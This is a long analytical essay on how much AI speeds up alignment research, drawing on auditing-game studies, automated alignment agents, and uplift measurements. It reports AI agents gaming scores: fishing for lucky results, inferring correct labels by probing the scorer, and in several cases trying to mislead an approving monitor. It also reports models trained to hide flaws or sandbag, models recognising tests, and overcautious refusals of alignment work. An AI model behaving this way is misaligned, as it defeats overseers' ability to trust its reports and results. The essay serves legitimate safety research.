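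The gain from running many investigations is smaller than it could have been. Ten independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would include at least one correct answer about 75% of the time. But somebody still has to recognise it among the wrong ones, and some correct answers seem to be missed at that step.

The human success rate of three out of four is also uncertain. With only four teams, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%. A single agent in mid-2025 was therefore probably worse than a team of researchers with three days, while the combined agents may or may not have been. The agents can replay the game from scratch any number of times, but the same researchers can't because they now know the answer.

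### What fifty-six flawed models add

An audit of one model with one flaw is weak evidence about auditing in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models to audit, using 14 behaviours such as flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, and inventing citations about AI safety. They instilled each behaviour with either example conversations or invented documents describing the model's behaviour, then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

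The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most configurations it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses. An AI classifier counted the audit as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
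| Chat and "honesty steering" of the target's internal activity | 22.3% |
| Chat and prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat and generated user messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat and plain text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |

Prefilling means writing the first words of the target's reply so that it has to continue from them. Generating user messages means having the target write what a user might say next. This second technique exposed a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how it treated staff of different companies. With this tool, the agent found the flaw in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, but it rarely found the flaw through chat alone.

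These tools helped only when a second model generated a varied set of prompts for them. When the agent had to write its own prompts, it succeeded no more often than with chat alone. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. When it could prefill the target's responses, it often supplied words that the target would probably have said anyway. An experienced researcher would presumably use the tools better, but this is untested because no people audited these 56 models.

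Access to a model's internals helped on some of the easier targets, but less than the best prompting tools did. With sparse autoencoder features, the agent went from 1 success in 16 to 8 in 16 on a model that was secretly sceptical of AI regulation. On another model, which cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers, the features pointed towards programming tests, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy compared with thinking of the right one.

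The Petri result shows how a tool that produces plenty of evidence can make an investigation worse. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and half of them tested ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. With the summaries, agents identified a model that defers to users in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17, but their successes on a model that withholds information to protect animals fell from 60 to 37. Petri's standard seed instructions are mostly about high-stakes sabotage, so the agents were following someone else's choice of which problems to look for. A human auditor given the same summaries might make the same mistake.

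The target model's training affected the success rate at least as much as the tools did. Averaged across tools, agents found 51.3% of the flaws in the easiest group of models and 22.2% in the hardest. The hardest group had been trained on example conversations and then with a stricter method of training them not to confess. In this group, no tool raised the success rate by more than about two percentage points. Each model had one deliberately implanted flaw, and flaws that emerge by accident in ordinary training may be more diffuse and harder to find.

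### Time and cost

Sheshadri and colleagues ran each of 13 configurations 16 times on each of 56 models, for a total of 11,648 audits. A human team that took three days per audit would need about 96 years. At Haiku 4.5's launch price of $5 per million output tokens, the 25,000 tokens the agent wrote in each audit would cost about 13 cents. Reading the tool outputs and running the target would add to this, probably several times over, but the total would still be tiny compared with three days of a research team's pay.

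The price matters less if the answer isn't reliable. An agent that succeeds in a third of its audits leaves a developer with ten guesses and no indication of which, if any, is right. Cheap audits are most useful when someone can check the guesses quickly, for example by asking the model the same question twice, posing as a member of a different company each time. They are much less reassuring when an agent finds nothing, because an agent that misses a problem usually reports nothing too.

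More capable agents would probably do better than these figures, which come from a small model released in 2025. But they may not do better against the targets that matter most, because the models they audit will also improve and perhaps get better at hiding things. Human researchers did less well in *Auditing games for sandbagging* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025), where the hidden flaw was deliberate underperformance on tests. Sheshadri and colleagues report that talking to the models was not enough to identify which were sandbagging.

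### Designing an evaluation from scratch

In the examples described so far, a person decided what to test or created the flaw to be found. METR gave models more of this work in its November 2026 capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one of the harder-to-score tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then rated. The staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

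The same article reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". The models had improved a good deal but still weren't producing evaluations that METR wanted, so either the bar was lower than being useful to METR, or "borderline" covers designs that staff could see some merit in but wouldn't use.

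This doesn't contradict the success of Petri and Bloom. Someone who asks Bloom to measure self-preservation has already decided that self-preservation matters and has described what it looks like. What remains is to produce many varied scenarios and grade them consistently, and models are good at that. METR's task also required deciding what was worth measuring and finding a design whose score would tell METR something it didn't know. A model could produce a thousand scenarios for a badly chosen measurement and be no closer to passing. (METR is also an unusually demanding customer, since designing evaluations is its main business.)

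How bad this result is for AI depends on how well human researchers would have done. Most first ideas for an evaluation are probably poor, whether they come from a person or a model. If one in ten designs by competent researchers were useful, a set of 20 would contain no useful ones about 12% of the time. Having raters score a mix of human and AI designs, without telling them which were which, would show how large the gap is. Raters who know that a design came from a model may also judge it more strictly or more leniently.

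### Where AI has a measured advantage

AI's clearest advantage over human researchers is volume. No research team could have carried out 11,648 audits or would want to write every conversation that Petri simulates. However, none of these studies timed researchers building the same evaluation with and without AI, and they compared the quality of AI and human work at only some of the steps. In 2022, AI wrote short test questions as well as people did. Bloom's best judge ranked transcripts much as Bloom's developers did, which makes it a plausible substitute for them rather than an improvement. In the one auditing game that both people and agents played, the people probably did better.

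The best evidence on how well AI chooses what to measure is METR's task, which lacks a human baseline. These studies also don't compare AI with people at checking whether an evaluation measures what it is meant to measure. Alignment work differs most from capabilities work in these two steps. So general progress in AI carries over to building evaluations, as the third premise requires, but the evidence is much stronger for producing them than for deciding which ones to build.

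## AI agents that run whole alignment projects, and their research judgement

Once someone has built an evaluation, an agent can use it to look for a fix. The agent proposes a way to train the model, tries it, reads the score and proposes something else. In two Anthropic experiments in 2026, agents that worked like this got higher scores than human researchers. But the humans worked under tighter limits, and in other tests from the same year, models were poor at judging research ideas they couldn't try out.

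### Learning from a weaker teacher

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe the earlier experiment, from spring 2026. It concerned weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to train AI systems that are better than they are at the task in question, so their feedback will contain mistakes. To study this on a small scale, researchers have a weak model label the training data for a stronger one, and measure how much of the strong model's ability survives:

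PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

PGR stands for "performance gap recovered". The gap is the difference in accuracy between the weak model and the strong model trained on correct labels. PGR is the fraction of that gap that the strong model closes when it is trained on the weak model's labels instead. If the weak model's accuracy is 60% and the strong model reaches 80% with correct labels, a PGR of 0.23 means that the strong model reaches 64.6% with the weak model's labels, and a PGR of 0.97 means that it reaches 79.4%.

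Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. They could invent methods, write code, train models and share their findings. A separate server scored their predictions. After five days, totaling 800 hours of agent time, the best method had a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.97. The run cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The human baseline was 0.23. Two of the researchers had spent seven days, or 112 hours of work at eight hours a day each, tuning four published methods that Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* calls some of the most promising. The bigger difference is that the people were tuning existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents clearly found something much better than the standard methods, but nobody tested what two people could have invented in the same time.

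Luck or cheating may also explain some of the 0.97. The agents could submit as often as they liked. In an extreme case, an agent trained from many random starting points, kept the best model and used it to train the next one. Agents also worked out correct labels by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score rose. On a coding version of the task, they ran the code to see whether it worked, so they didn't need the weak model's labels. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks.

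They therefore tested two of the methods on new data. The best one worked on both maths and coding problems, but the other worked only on maths. In the test closest to real use, they tried a leading method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It raised the score by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspected that they had applied it badly, since they tried only one simple way of extracting the model's preferences.

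People also influenced the search by starting each agent from a different broad direction. These agents improved faster and scored higher than agents left to choose their own, which soon converged on a few approaches. But agents did much worse when Claude gave them more detailed guidance by writing a large pool of specific ideas in advance, because many ideas that sounded sensible failed in practice.

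### Ten failures with existing tests

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, moved from one problem to ten. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful. The models to be fixed were small open ones, with two to seven billion parameters. For each failure, the experiment went as follows:

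1. Four agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 surveyed the existing research.
2. Five more agents proposed training methods in parallel, and described each one in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. An AI monitor checked the code for banned shortcuts, such as copying a stronger model's answers.
4. The agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks.
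5. The agents read each other's results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The score is the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the method closes. The program takes the geometric mean across the benchmarks, so the score is zero if even one fails to improve. A method also scores zero if it significantly damages the model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

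The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants). For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. So the people who assembled several different tests of each failure did an important part of the work.

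In a test closer to how a laboratory might use such agents, Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The agent used only about 2,400 training examples, but it was optimising for the same audit used to score it, while Anthropic's training had to cover far more than ten failures.

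### What the human baseline was

The comparison used 30 human ideas, which came from 28 researchers. The researchers had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours, at $150 an hour, to develop a training method, which Chen and colleagues then implemented. They could not see how the method scored and then try again.

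The baseline therefore measures the quality of an experienced researcher's first idea, before any experiments. In a day of ordinary research, the researcher would also run something and learn from it. The agents' result, by contrast, is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts for each failure. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an earlier version of the paper with a bolder title, give figures for the seven failures that people worked on:

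| Failure | Human ideas | Gap closed by best human idea | Gap closed by best agent method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 6 | 51% | 82% |
| Sycophancy | 4 | 12% | 26% |
| Jailbreaks | 7 | 10% | 67% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 3 | 2% | 79% |
| Power seeking | 1 | 0% | 41% |
| Reward hacking | 5 | 0% | 96% |
| Social bias | 4 | 0% | 60% |

The human column includes only ideas that passed the check on the model's other abilities. The one idea for power seeking closed 23% of the gap but failed that check, so it counts as zero. The geometric mean also penalizes first attempts heavily, since an idea that closed 60% of the gap on three benchmarks but made the fourth slightly worse would score zero. An agent with that result could fix the problem on the fourth benchmark in its next attempt.

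Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports a wider gap for deception, 85% for the agents against 20% for humans. Those figures seem to compare the agents' best ideas, averaged over several runs, with the average human idea. The best human idea for deception did much better than 20%.

Taking the best of 150 noisy scores also overstates the agents' performance. If 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would appear about 8 points better than it was. That is far too small to explain the jailbreak result, but it would be more than half of the lead on sycophancy.

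The time the agents needed is better evidence of how good their ideas were. On the four failures where a human idea scored above zero, the team of five agents took an average of 8.6 hours to beat the best human idea. For jailbreaks, it took 14.5 hours to beat an idea that closed only 10% of the gap. The agents' early proposals were therefore not obviously better than the researchers' best. Their advantage came from testing many ideas and learning from the results, which was cheap. At roughly $4 an hour each, five agents cost about $170 for 8.6 hours, plus the GPUs, while a researcher costs $1,200 for eight hours.

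Chen and colleagues also gave 30 new runs a human idea to start from. These runs did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, so current agents may not need an experienced researcher to suggest one. This differs from the spring result, but these agents were newer and had read a survey of earlier work. In a single run on sycophancy, removing that survey lowered the score from 29% to 21%. The agents still drew on published research, and on sycophancy 98% of their methods followed the same approach from the literature.

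### Judging ideas without trying them

A researcher often has to choose between projects before anyone has run an experiment. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well AI models make this choice using *TASTE*, a set of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals for which experts had labelled the better one. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for people.

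With only 92 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the model's score runs from about 50% to 70%. Coin flips would match 55 or more of the labels about 4% of the time, and the best of several models that were only guessing would do so more often. So it isn't clear that the best model could tell which proposal was better, but it was probably worse at this than people. The choices were also hard. Based on the human estimate, a competent person would disagree with the labels on nearly a quarter of the pairs, so a model couldn't be expected to score close to 100%.

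In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two of the models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With 92 pairs, guessing will often score anywhere from 40% to 60%, so the rerun is better read as a lack of visible progress than as a decline. The lack of progress is still surprising, since these models were far ahead of earlier ones on most other tests.

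Anthropic got a more favourable result from a different test, in which Claude Mythos Preview chose a better next step than the company's researchers 64% of the time. That figure depends heavily on which moments the test includes, so it may not really contradict *TASTE*.

Suppose that researchers choose a good next step 80% of the time and a model does so 60% of the time, independently of each other. Over all their decisions, the model would do better than the researcher in 12% of cases (0.2 × 0.6) and worse in 32% (0.8 × 0.4). If the test included only moments when the researcher took a wrong turn, the model would do better in 60% of cases and never worse, despite its poorer judgement overall. A figure of 64% on such a test would mean that the model could often have caught a mistake, which is useful, but it would not justify letting the model choose every step. On a random sample of decisions,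 the same figure would be strong evidence that the model had better judgement than the researchers.

The two tests also require different kinds of judgement. Someone midway through a project can use code, logs and recent results, and an experiment may soon show whether the next step was right. A proposal offers much less evidence, and finding out whether it was worth funding could take a year. *TASTE* also treats the experts' opinion as correct, so a model could lose marks for spotting something the experts had missed. This probably explains few of the errors, but nobody can tell how many without carrying out the proposals.

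### Longer tasks with checkable answers

In METR's November 2026 capability update, Kinniment and colleagues found that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. These horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

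The growth rate is more reliable than the 27-hour horizon. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, notes that METR mostly estimated how long people would need for the new tasks instead of timing them. (The "week" in that title comes from another news outlet and is longer than METR's figure.) *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) is a reanalysis of METR's data that allows for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

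ErnestScribbler could not test one bias that might also affect the trend. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows.

The same proportional increase in task length may not always add the same difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier progress less impressive than it looked. It matters less for progress since March 2025, because the best models could already do tasks longer than 30 minutes by then.

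METR also included tasks that call for judgement. Models had to design evaluations, but none produced anything METR would use. They also had to score philosophical arguments, which Newsroom America reports they did less well than people. METR had too few of these tasks to fit a trend, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish. So there is a fast, well-measured trend on one kind of task, but only a few scattered results on judgement tasks, which bear more on whether AI can replace a researcher.

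### Whether a score makes the difference

These results suggest that, as a rule, AI does well where a score exists and badly elsewhere. This pattern makes sense because companies train models by reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can check the answer, so models get the most practice on checkable tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that the faster progress it found on its indices may not extend to work that is harder to verify.

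Results from real work point the same way. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, including the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's own capabilities index. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons at an 80% success rate, extrapolated from METR's chart, with AI companies' own data on delegated work. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. According to Faisal, Naam puts the real horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

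A task can be hard to score even if doing it takes little judgement. Some delegated tasks probably fail only because the request left out background, which access to the team's notes could supply. But more information about the team may not help at all with choosing which of two proposals deserves a year of work. Naam's ratios combine failures from missing background with failures of judgement, so they can't show how much of the shortfall is due to poor judgement.

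Some evidence goes against the rule. Models have got better at METR's evaluation-design task, so they seem to improve even on work without an automatic score. Human judgement isn't always a high standard, either. In the spring experiment, the agents succeeded in many directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail, which led the team to ask whether a researcher needs taste at all, or just a varied enough set of ideas to test.

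How much poor judgement matters depends on how long it takes to test an idea. Suppose that 5% of an agent's ideas are good, compared with 30% of an experienced researcher's. If a test takes 30 minutes and the agent can run 150 of them, it's almost certain to find a good idea. If each test takes months and there is time for only three, the agent has a 14% chance of finding one and the researcher a 66% chance. Quick, accurate feedback can therefore make up for poor judgement, and it seems to explain these results better than whether a task has a score. *TASTE*, for example, has a score, but the models don't have access to it while they are choosing.

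Alignment tests may be getting slower. Chen and colleagues expect some of the harder failures to appear only when agents work for days at a time, so observing them reliably could take many long runs. They worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

Agents can also produce a score quickly while missing the point of the task. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three projects at Arcadia Impact, reports that agents often did this and sometimes cheated openly. Each run produced a couple of hundred pull requests full of jargon, and researchers who looked through them often came away with the wrong impression. Chen and colleagues found less cheating, in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent reran the same method hoping for a lucky score, but in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that had to approve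 its plan.

A monitor can look for cheating, but *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated alignment research could go badly wrong even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage it. On questions where human judgement is unreliable, people won't notice the agents' mistakes, and those mistakes will end up in the safety case, the argument that a new model is safe to use. People could then rely on a dangerous model because the research said it was safe. If an agent visibly fails at such questions, people just have to do the work themselves, so the more serious risk comes from agents whose answers are convincing but wrong.

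## Whether alignment researchers gain as much as capabilities researchers

People still direct most alignment research, so the third premise also depends on how much AI helps them compared with capabilities researchers. Relative uplift is the gain in alignment research divided by the gain in capabilities research. If AI makes alignment researchers 3 times as productive and capabilities researchers 4 times as productive, relative uplift is 0.75. A value above 1 means alignment research gains more.

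The ratio can compare either researchers' output or the two fields' progress, which may differ because progress also depends on computing power. It also requires deciding what counts as alignment. According to *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, alignment researchers don't generally see the two kinds of research as mutually exclusive. For example, a better way of training a model to follow instructions makes the model both easier to control and more useful. It may therefore be better to classify projects than people, and to count mixed projects separately.

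### Why a high figure for both is not enough

Suppose that, without AI, alignment researchers would need ten years to learn how to make a certain kind of system safe, and capabilities researchers would need six years to build it. If AI speeds up both fields fourfold, the system still comes first, arriving in 1.5 years while the safety work takes 2.5. For the safety work to finish in time, AI would have to speed up alignment research by at least 10/6, or about 1.7, times as much as capabilities research.

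A high uplift in both fields also gives safety researchers less time with each generation of AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if capabilities advance twice as fast, they have half as long to use AI at any given level before something stronger replaces it. If they also work twice as fast, they get as much done with each generation as before. But some of what safety depends on may not speed up at all. Chan and colleagues note that it already takes years to understand a new technology's effects and develop responses to them. Even a relative uplift of 1 could therefore leave people less prepared than slower progress would.

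### What the published data show for each field

No one seems to have published a measurement of how much AI speeds up alignment researchers relative to capabilities researchers. In April 2026, Anthropic asked whether its models could give alignment researchers the same kind of uplift they give to the development of new models, but the question can't be answered from its published data.

Anthropic's 2025 study of its own staff comes closest to separating alignment researchers from capabilities researchers. It sorted Claude Code transcripts by team, which shows what each team used the tool for but not how much the team gained. The pre-training team used it mostly to build new features (54.6% of its use), and much of that was running extra experiments. The Alignment & Safety team used it for front-end development more than any other team did, often to make charts of its data. But front-end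 work was only 7.5% of that team's use, and it was 7.4% for the post-training team, much of whose work makes models more capable. These figures are therefore weak evidence that AI helped capabilities researchers with their core work and alignment researchers with extras.

The survey in the same study was too small to compare teams. Anthropic posted it on Slack and messaged 207 people in 20 teams. Of those people, 64 replied, or about three per team.

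OpenAI's figures on agent use, experiments and success rates cover its whole research organisation and don't separate alignment researchers from the rest. METR's survey of 349 technical workers doesn't report results for alignment and capabilities researchers separately either. METR's own staff reported low gains, perhaps because they work on evaluating AI risks, or perhaps because they were more realistic than other respondents.

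METR collected more data than it had time to analyse, including examples of what people used AI for, so it might be possible to sort its 71 researchers by field. But the groups would be small, and individuals vary a lot. If they varied as much as the seven staff whose transcripts METR analysed, two teams of seven could easily differ by a factor of 1.5 by chance.

*I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, by an interpretability researcher, gives a more detailed estimate for a single project. The team was developing a way to split a network's parameters into simpler components. It spent most of its time training toy models with many combinations of settings, studying the results, and changing the settings or the training method. The researcher thought that AI had recently made this work 1.5 to 2 times as fast. With 6 to 12 more months of improvements to tools, but no better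 models, many agents repeating these steps might make it 3 to 5 times as fast.

Two months later the researcher cut that forecast to 1.5 to 2 times. The team had moved from toy models to real ones, so runs that had taken less than an hour now took more than three, and the results were harder to interpret. People also had to think harder about which variants were worth trying. These are one person's guesses, but the forecast more than halved within a single research agenda. A comparison between alignment and capabilities researchers could therefore depend heavily on which projects each group was working on.

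### Fewer scores and more judgement

People who expect alignment to gain less usually argue that its results are harder to check. Lermen (*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, 2026) argues that capabilities research has clear metrics that automated researchers can optimise, and that a model cannot fake high performance on them. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the best models' scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026. Honesty and a lack of interest in power are much harder to define and score.

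A model can also behave well because it has noticed that it is being tested. Lermen cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, in which probes of the model's internal activity found signs that it had noticed in 29% of transcripts, although it said so in only about 1%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signal, misaligned behaviour increased modestly. An alignment researcher whose model gets a better score therefore still has to check whether the model has improved or only recognised the test. AI may produce the score in an hour without making this check much faster.

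Lermen slightly overstates the contrast, because models can also cheat on capabilities tests, for instance by hard-coding the expected answers. But researchers can usually expose this by trying new problems, whereas a model that recognises one alignment test may also recognise the next. Some alignment problems also have usable scores, and Anthropic's agents made good progress on ten such problems.

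The other reason is that alignment research may need more judgement. Africa reports that three of the five research agendas he considered still lacked the right precise questions. He expected AI to help with finding them by a factor of only about 2, far less than with execution.

Suppose, for example, that an alignment researcher spends half her time working out what to ask and half on execution, while a capabilities researcher spends a fifth of his time on the first and the rest on the second. AI makes both twice as fast at working out what to ask. The table compares how much faster each would get through their old mix of work as AI gets better at execution.

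| Speedup of execution | Alignment researcher | Capabilities researcher | Relative uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 2.0x | 2.0x | 1.0 |
| 10x | 3.3x | 5.6x | 0.6 |
| Instant | 4.0x | 10.0x | 0.4 |

The shares of time are invented, but the pattern holds whenever alignment researchers spend more of their time on the part that AI speeds up less. Both researchers keep getting faster while relative uplift falls. So equal gains in an early survey would be weak evidence that the gains would stay equal.

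Refusals also hinder alignment researchers, largely regardless of how difficult their work is. Africa mentions evidence from AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, that Claude refuses too many requests related to alignment research. Someone who needs examples of a model lying to test a lie detector may have to work around a refusal first. Developers could probably reduce this problem fairly quickly, for example by giving vetted researchers a version that refuses less.

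### Less dependence on computing power

Alignment researchers could still gain more, because much of their work needs less computing power. A capabilities researcher with a new training method may have to wait for a share of a large cluster to test it, however quickly AI writes the code. An alignment researcher can often start with a small model.

Greenblatt's formula gives labour an exponent of 0.55, so Kwa's uplift of 2.83 makes algorithmic progress 1.77 times as fast. If alignment research depended more on labour, with an exponent of 0.8, the same uplift would make it 2.83^0.8, or about 2.3, times as fast. The speedup in alignment would then be about 1.3 times the speedup in capabilities. Alignment would keep up with capabilities even if AI made alignment researchers only about 2.04 times as productive, compared with 2.83 times for capabilities researchers.

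The 0.8 is an illustrative assumption. There seems to be no published estimate of the exponent for alignment, and it probably varies a lot between projects. The interpretability team's work depended more on computing power after it moved to real models. Theory needs hardly any computing power but is among the hardest work to check, so AI may give theorists a smaller uplift to begin with.

A field that depends less on computing power benefits less when computing power grows. Kwa puts current growth at threefold a year. With a weight of 0.45 on computing power, this growth multiplies research effort in capabilities by 3^0.45, or 1.64. With a weight of 0.2, it multiplies effort in alignment by 3^0.2, or 1.25. Combined with the gains from AI, research effort is multiplied by about 2.9 in both fields, so one year of growth in computing power would eliminate alignment's advantage. This assumes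 that alignment teams get their full share of the new computing power.

### Weighing the two arguments

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* tries to weigh these considerations against each other. It scores five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research from 1 to 10 on seven factors. A higher score means that the factor makes the area easier to speed up with AI. Averaging the scores within each field gives the following:

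| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Limited by labour rather than computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Engineering rather than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Low risk of sabotage by scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
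| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

The post concludes that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times as fast before most areas of safety research do. But its two most heavily weighted factors nearly cancel each other out. Most of the gap between the two fields' weighted averages comes from three other factors, which are that safety research needs more insight, scheming AI has more reason to sabotage it, and companies have less incentive to automate it. The result is fairly robust to the weight on computing power, because that weight would have to rise from 2.5 to about 5.4 to make the averages equal.

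The scores are less secure. The author thought about them for about a week, combining personal judgement with ratings from three AI models, and asks readers to take the conclusions lightly. Scores also vary a good deal between areas within each field. Tests for dangerous capabilities score 5.93, above the 5.37 for better pre-training algorithms, while alignment theory scores only 4.04.

A commenter objected that the model assumes capabilities research needs little creativity. That may be true of improving today's language models, but perhaps not of finding something as important as the transformer, the design they are based on. The author agreed that the forecast would matter much less if progress came from a new kind of system. Feedback in capabilities research may also get slower, because testing whether a change helps an agent do a week's work may require week-long runs unless researchers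 can find a quicker test that predicts the result.

The argument that alignment gains less still seems stronger, at least for work that depends on judgement. The opposing argument, about compute, relies on an exponent nobody has measured, and it weakens as computing power grows. For empirical work that uses small models and has a decent metric, there is little reason to expect a large difference in either direction.

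### A study that would measure the difference

Alignment and capabilities researchers at the same laboratory, using the same tools, could answer the same questions and keep the same task logs. METR's question about how long equally valuable work would take without AI would suit both groups. Any exaggeration common to both groups would cancel out, as it would in comparisons between years.

One group might exaggerate its speedup more than the other, though. A capabilities researcher may learn within days that an agent's idea doesn't work, while an alignment researcher may count a worthless result as a gain for months. The logs have a similar weakness if a model estimates how long each task would have taken by hand, because its estimates may be worse for unusual alignment tasks. Having both groups do a random sample of tasks without AI would provide a check.

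The study would therefore also need people to judge the results later, without knowing which work had used AI. Since few researchers now work without AI, the study could instead randomly assign each new project either the newest model or one from a year earlier. After six to twelve months, reviewers from the same field would estimate how many months of unaided work each result was worth. Someone would first have to rewrite the results in a common format, so that the style didn't reveal which model the researchers had used.

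Reviewers would not have to compare alignment projects with capabilities projects, such as a lie detector with a better training method. If alignment projects were worth an average of 6 months with the new model and 4 with the old one, the alignment gain would be 1.5. If capabilities projects were worth 10 and 5 months, the capabilities gain would be 2, and relative uplift would be 1.5 divided by 2, or 0.75. Repeating the study with later models would show whether alignment was falling further behind.

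If projects within a field typically differ in value by a factor of about 2.2, such a study would need roughly 170 projects to have an 80% chance of detecting a relative uplift of 0.5, and nearly 1,000 to have the same chance of detecting one of 0.75. A large laboratory might reach 170, but only by counting fairly short pieces of work as projects, and these are the least likely to depend on choosing the right question.

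## Whether uplift measurements have given early warning

The fourth premise is that uplift rises gradually enough before full automation to give warning. Nobody can fully test this, because full automation hadn't arrived by December 2026. But the record shows whether earlier measurements gave early warning of later results, especially METR's November 2026 finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

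### Which measure moved first

Model capabilities changed first. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that models' time horizons had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. He concluded that progress was probably somewhat, but not much, faster than before.

| Published | Measure | Reading |
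|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | METR's first trial | Tasks took 19% longer with AI |
| August 2025 | Time horizons | Doubling time had fallen to about 135 days |
| December 2025 | Anthropic's staff survey | People felt 50% more productive |
| February 2026 | METR's follow-up trial | Tasks took 4% or 18% less time, depending on the group, but zero effect was possible |
| April 2026 | Anthropic's capabilities index | The slope was 1.9 or 4.3 times the old one |
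| April 2026 | Anthropic's staff poll | People reported a gain of about 4x |
| June 2026 | Anthropic's code count | Engineers merged eight times as much code as in 2024 |
| August 2026 | Anthropic's risk report | AI had sped up research, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| September 2026 | Share of work that Claude leads | 26%, up from under 1% in February |
| November 2026 | METR's assessment | Models were improving about twice as fast |

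The change in time horizons was public more than 14 months before METR's assessment. The first staff survey came out 11 months before the assessment, the index and the poll seven months before, and the code count five months before.

But the two earliest signs were weak warnings. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of the four capability metrics it tested, including time horizons, and that reasoning models seemed to be the cause. The acceleration in time horizons therefore probably didn't come from AI helping researchers. It could still be a useful sign, since agents have to get better before they can provide much uplift, but it doesn't show how much uplift will follow. Developers in METR's first trial badly misjudged their own speed, so the staff survey might well have shown a gain in 2025 even if there had been none.

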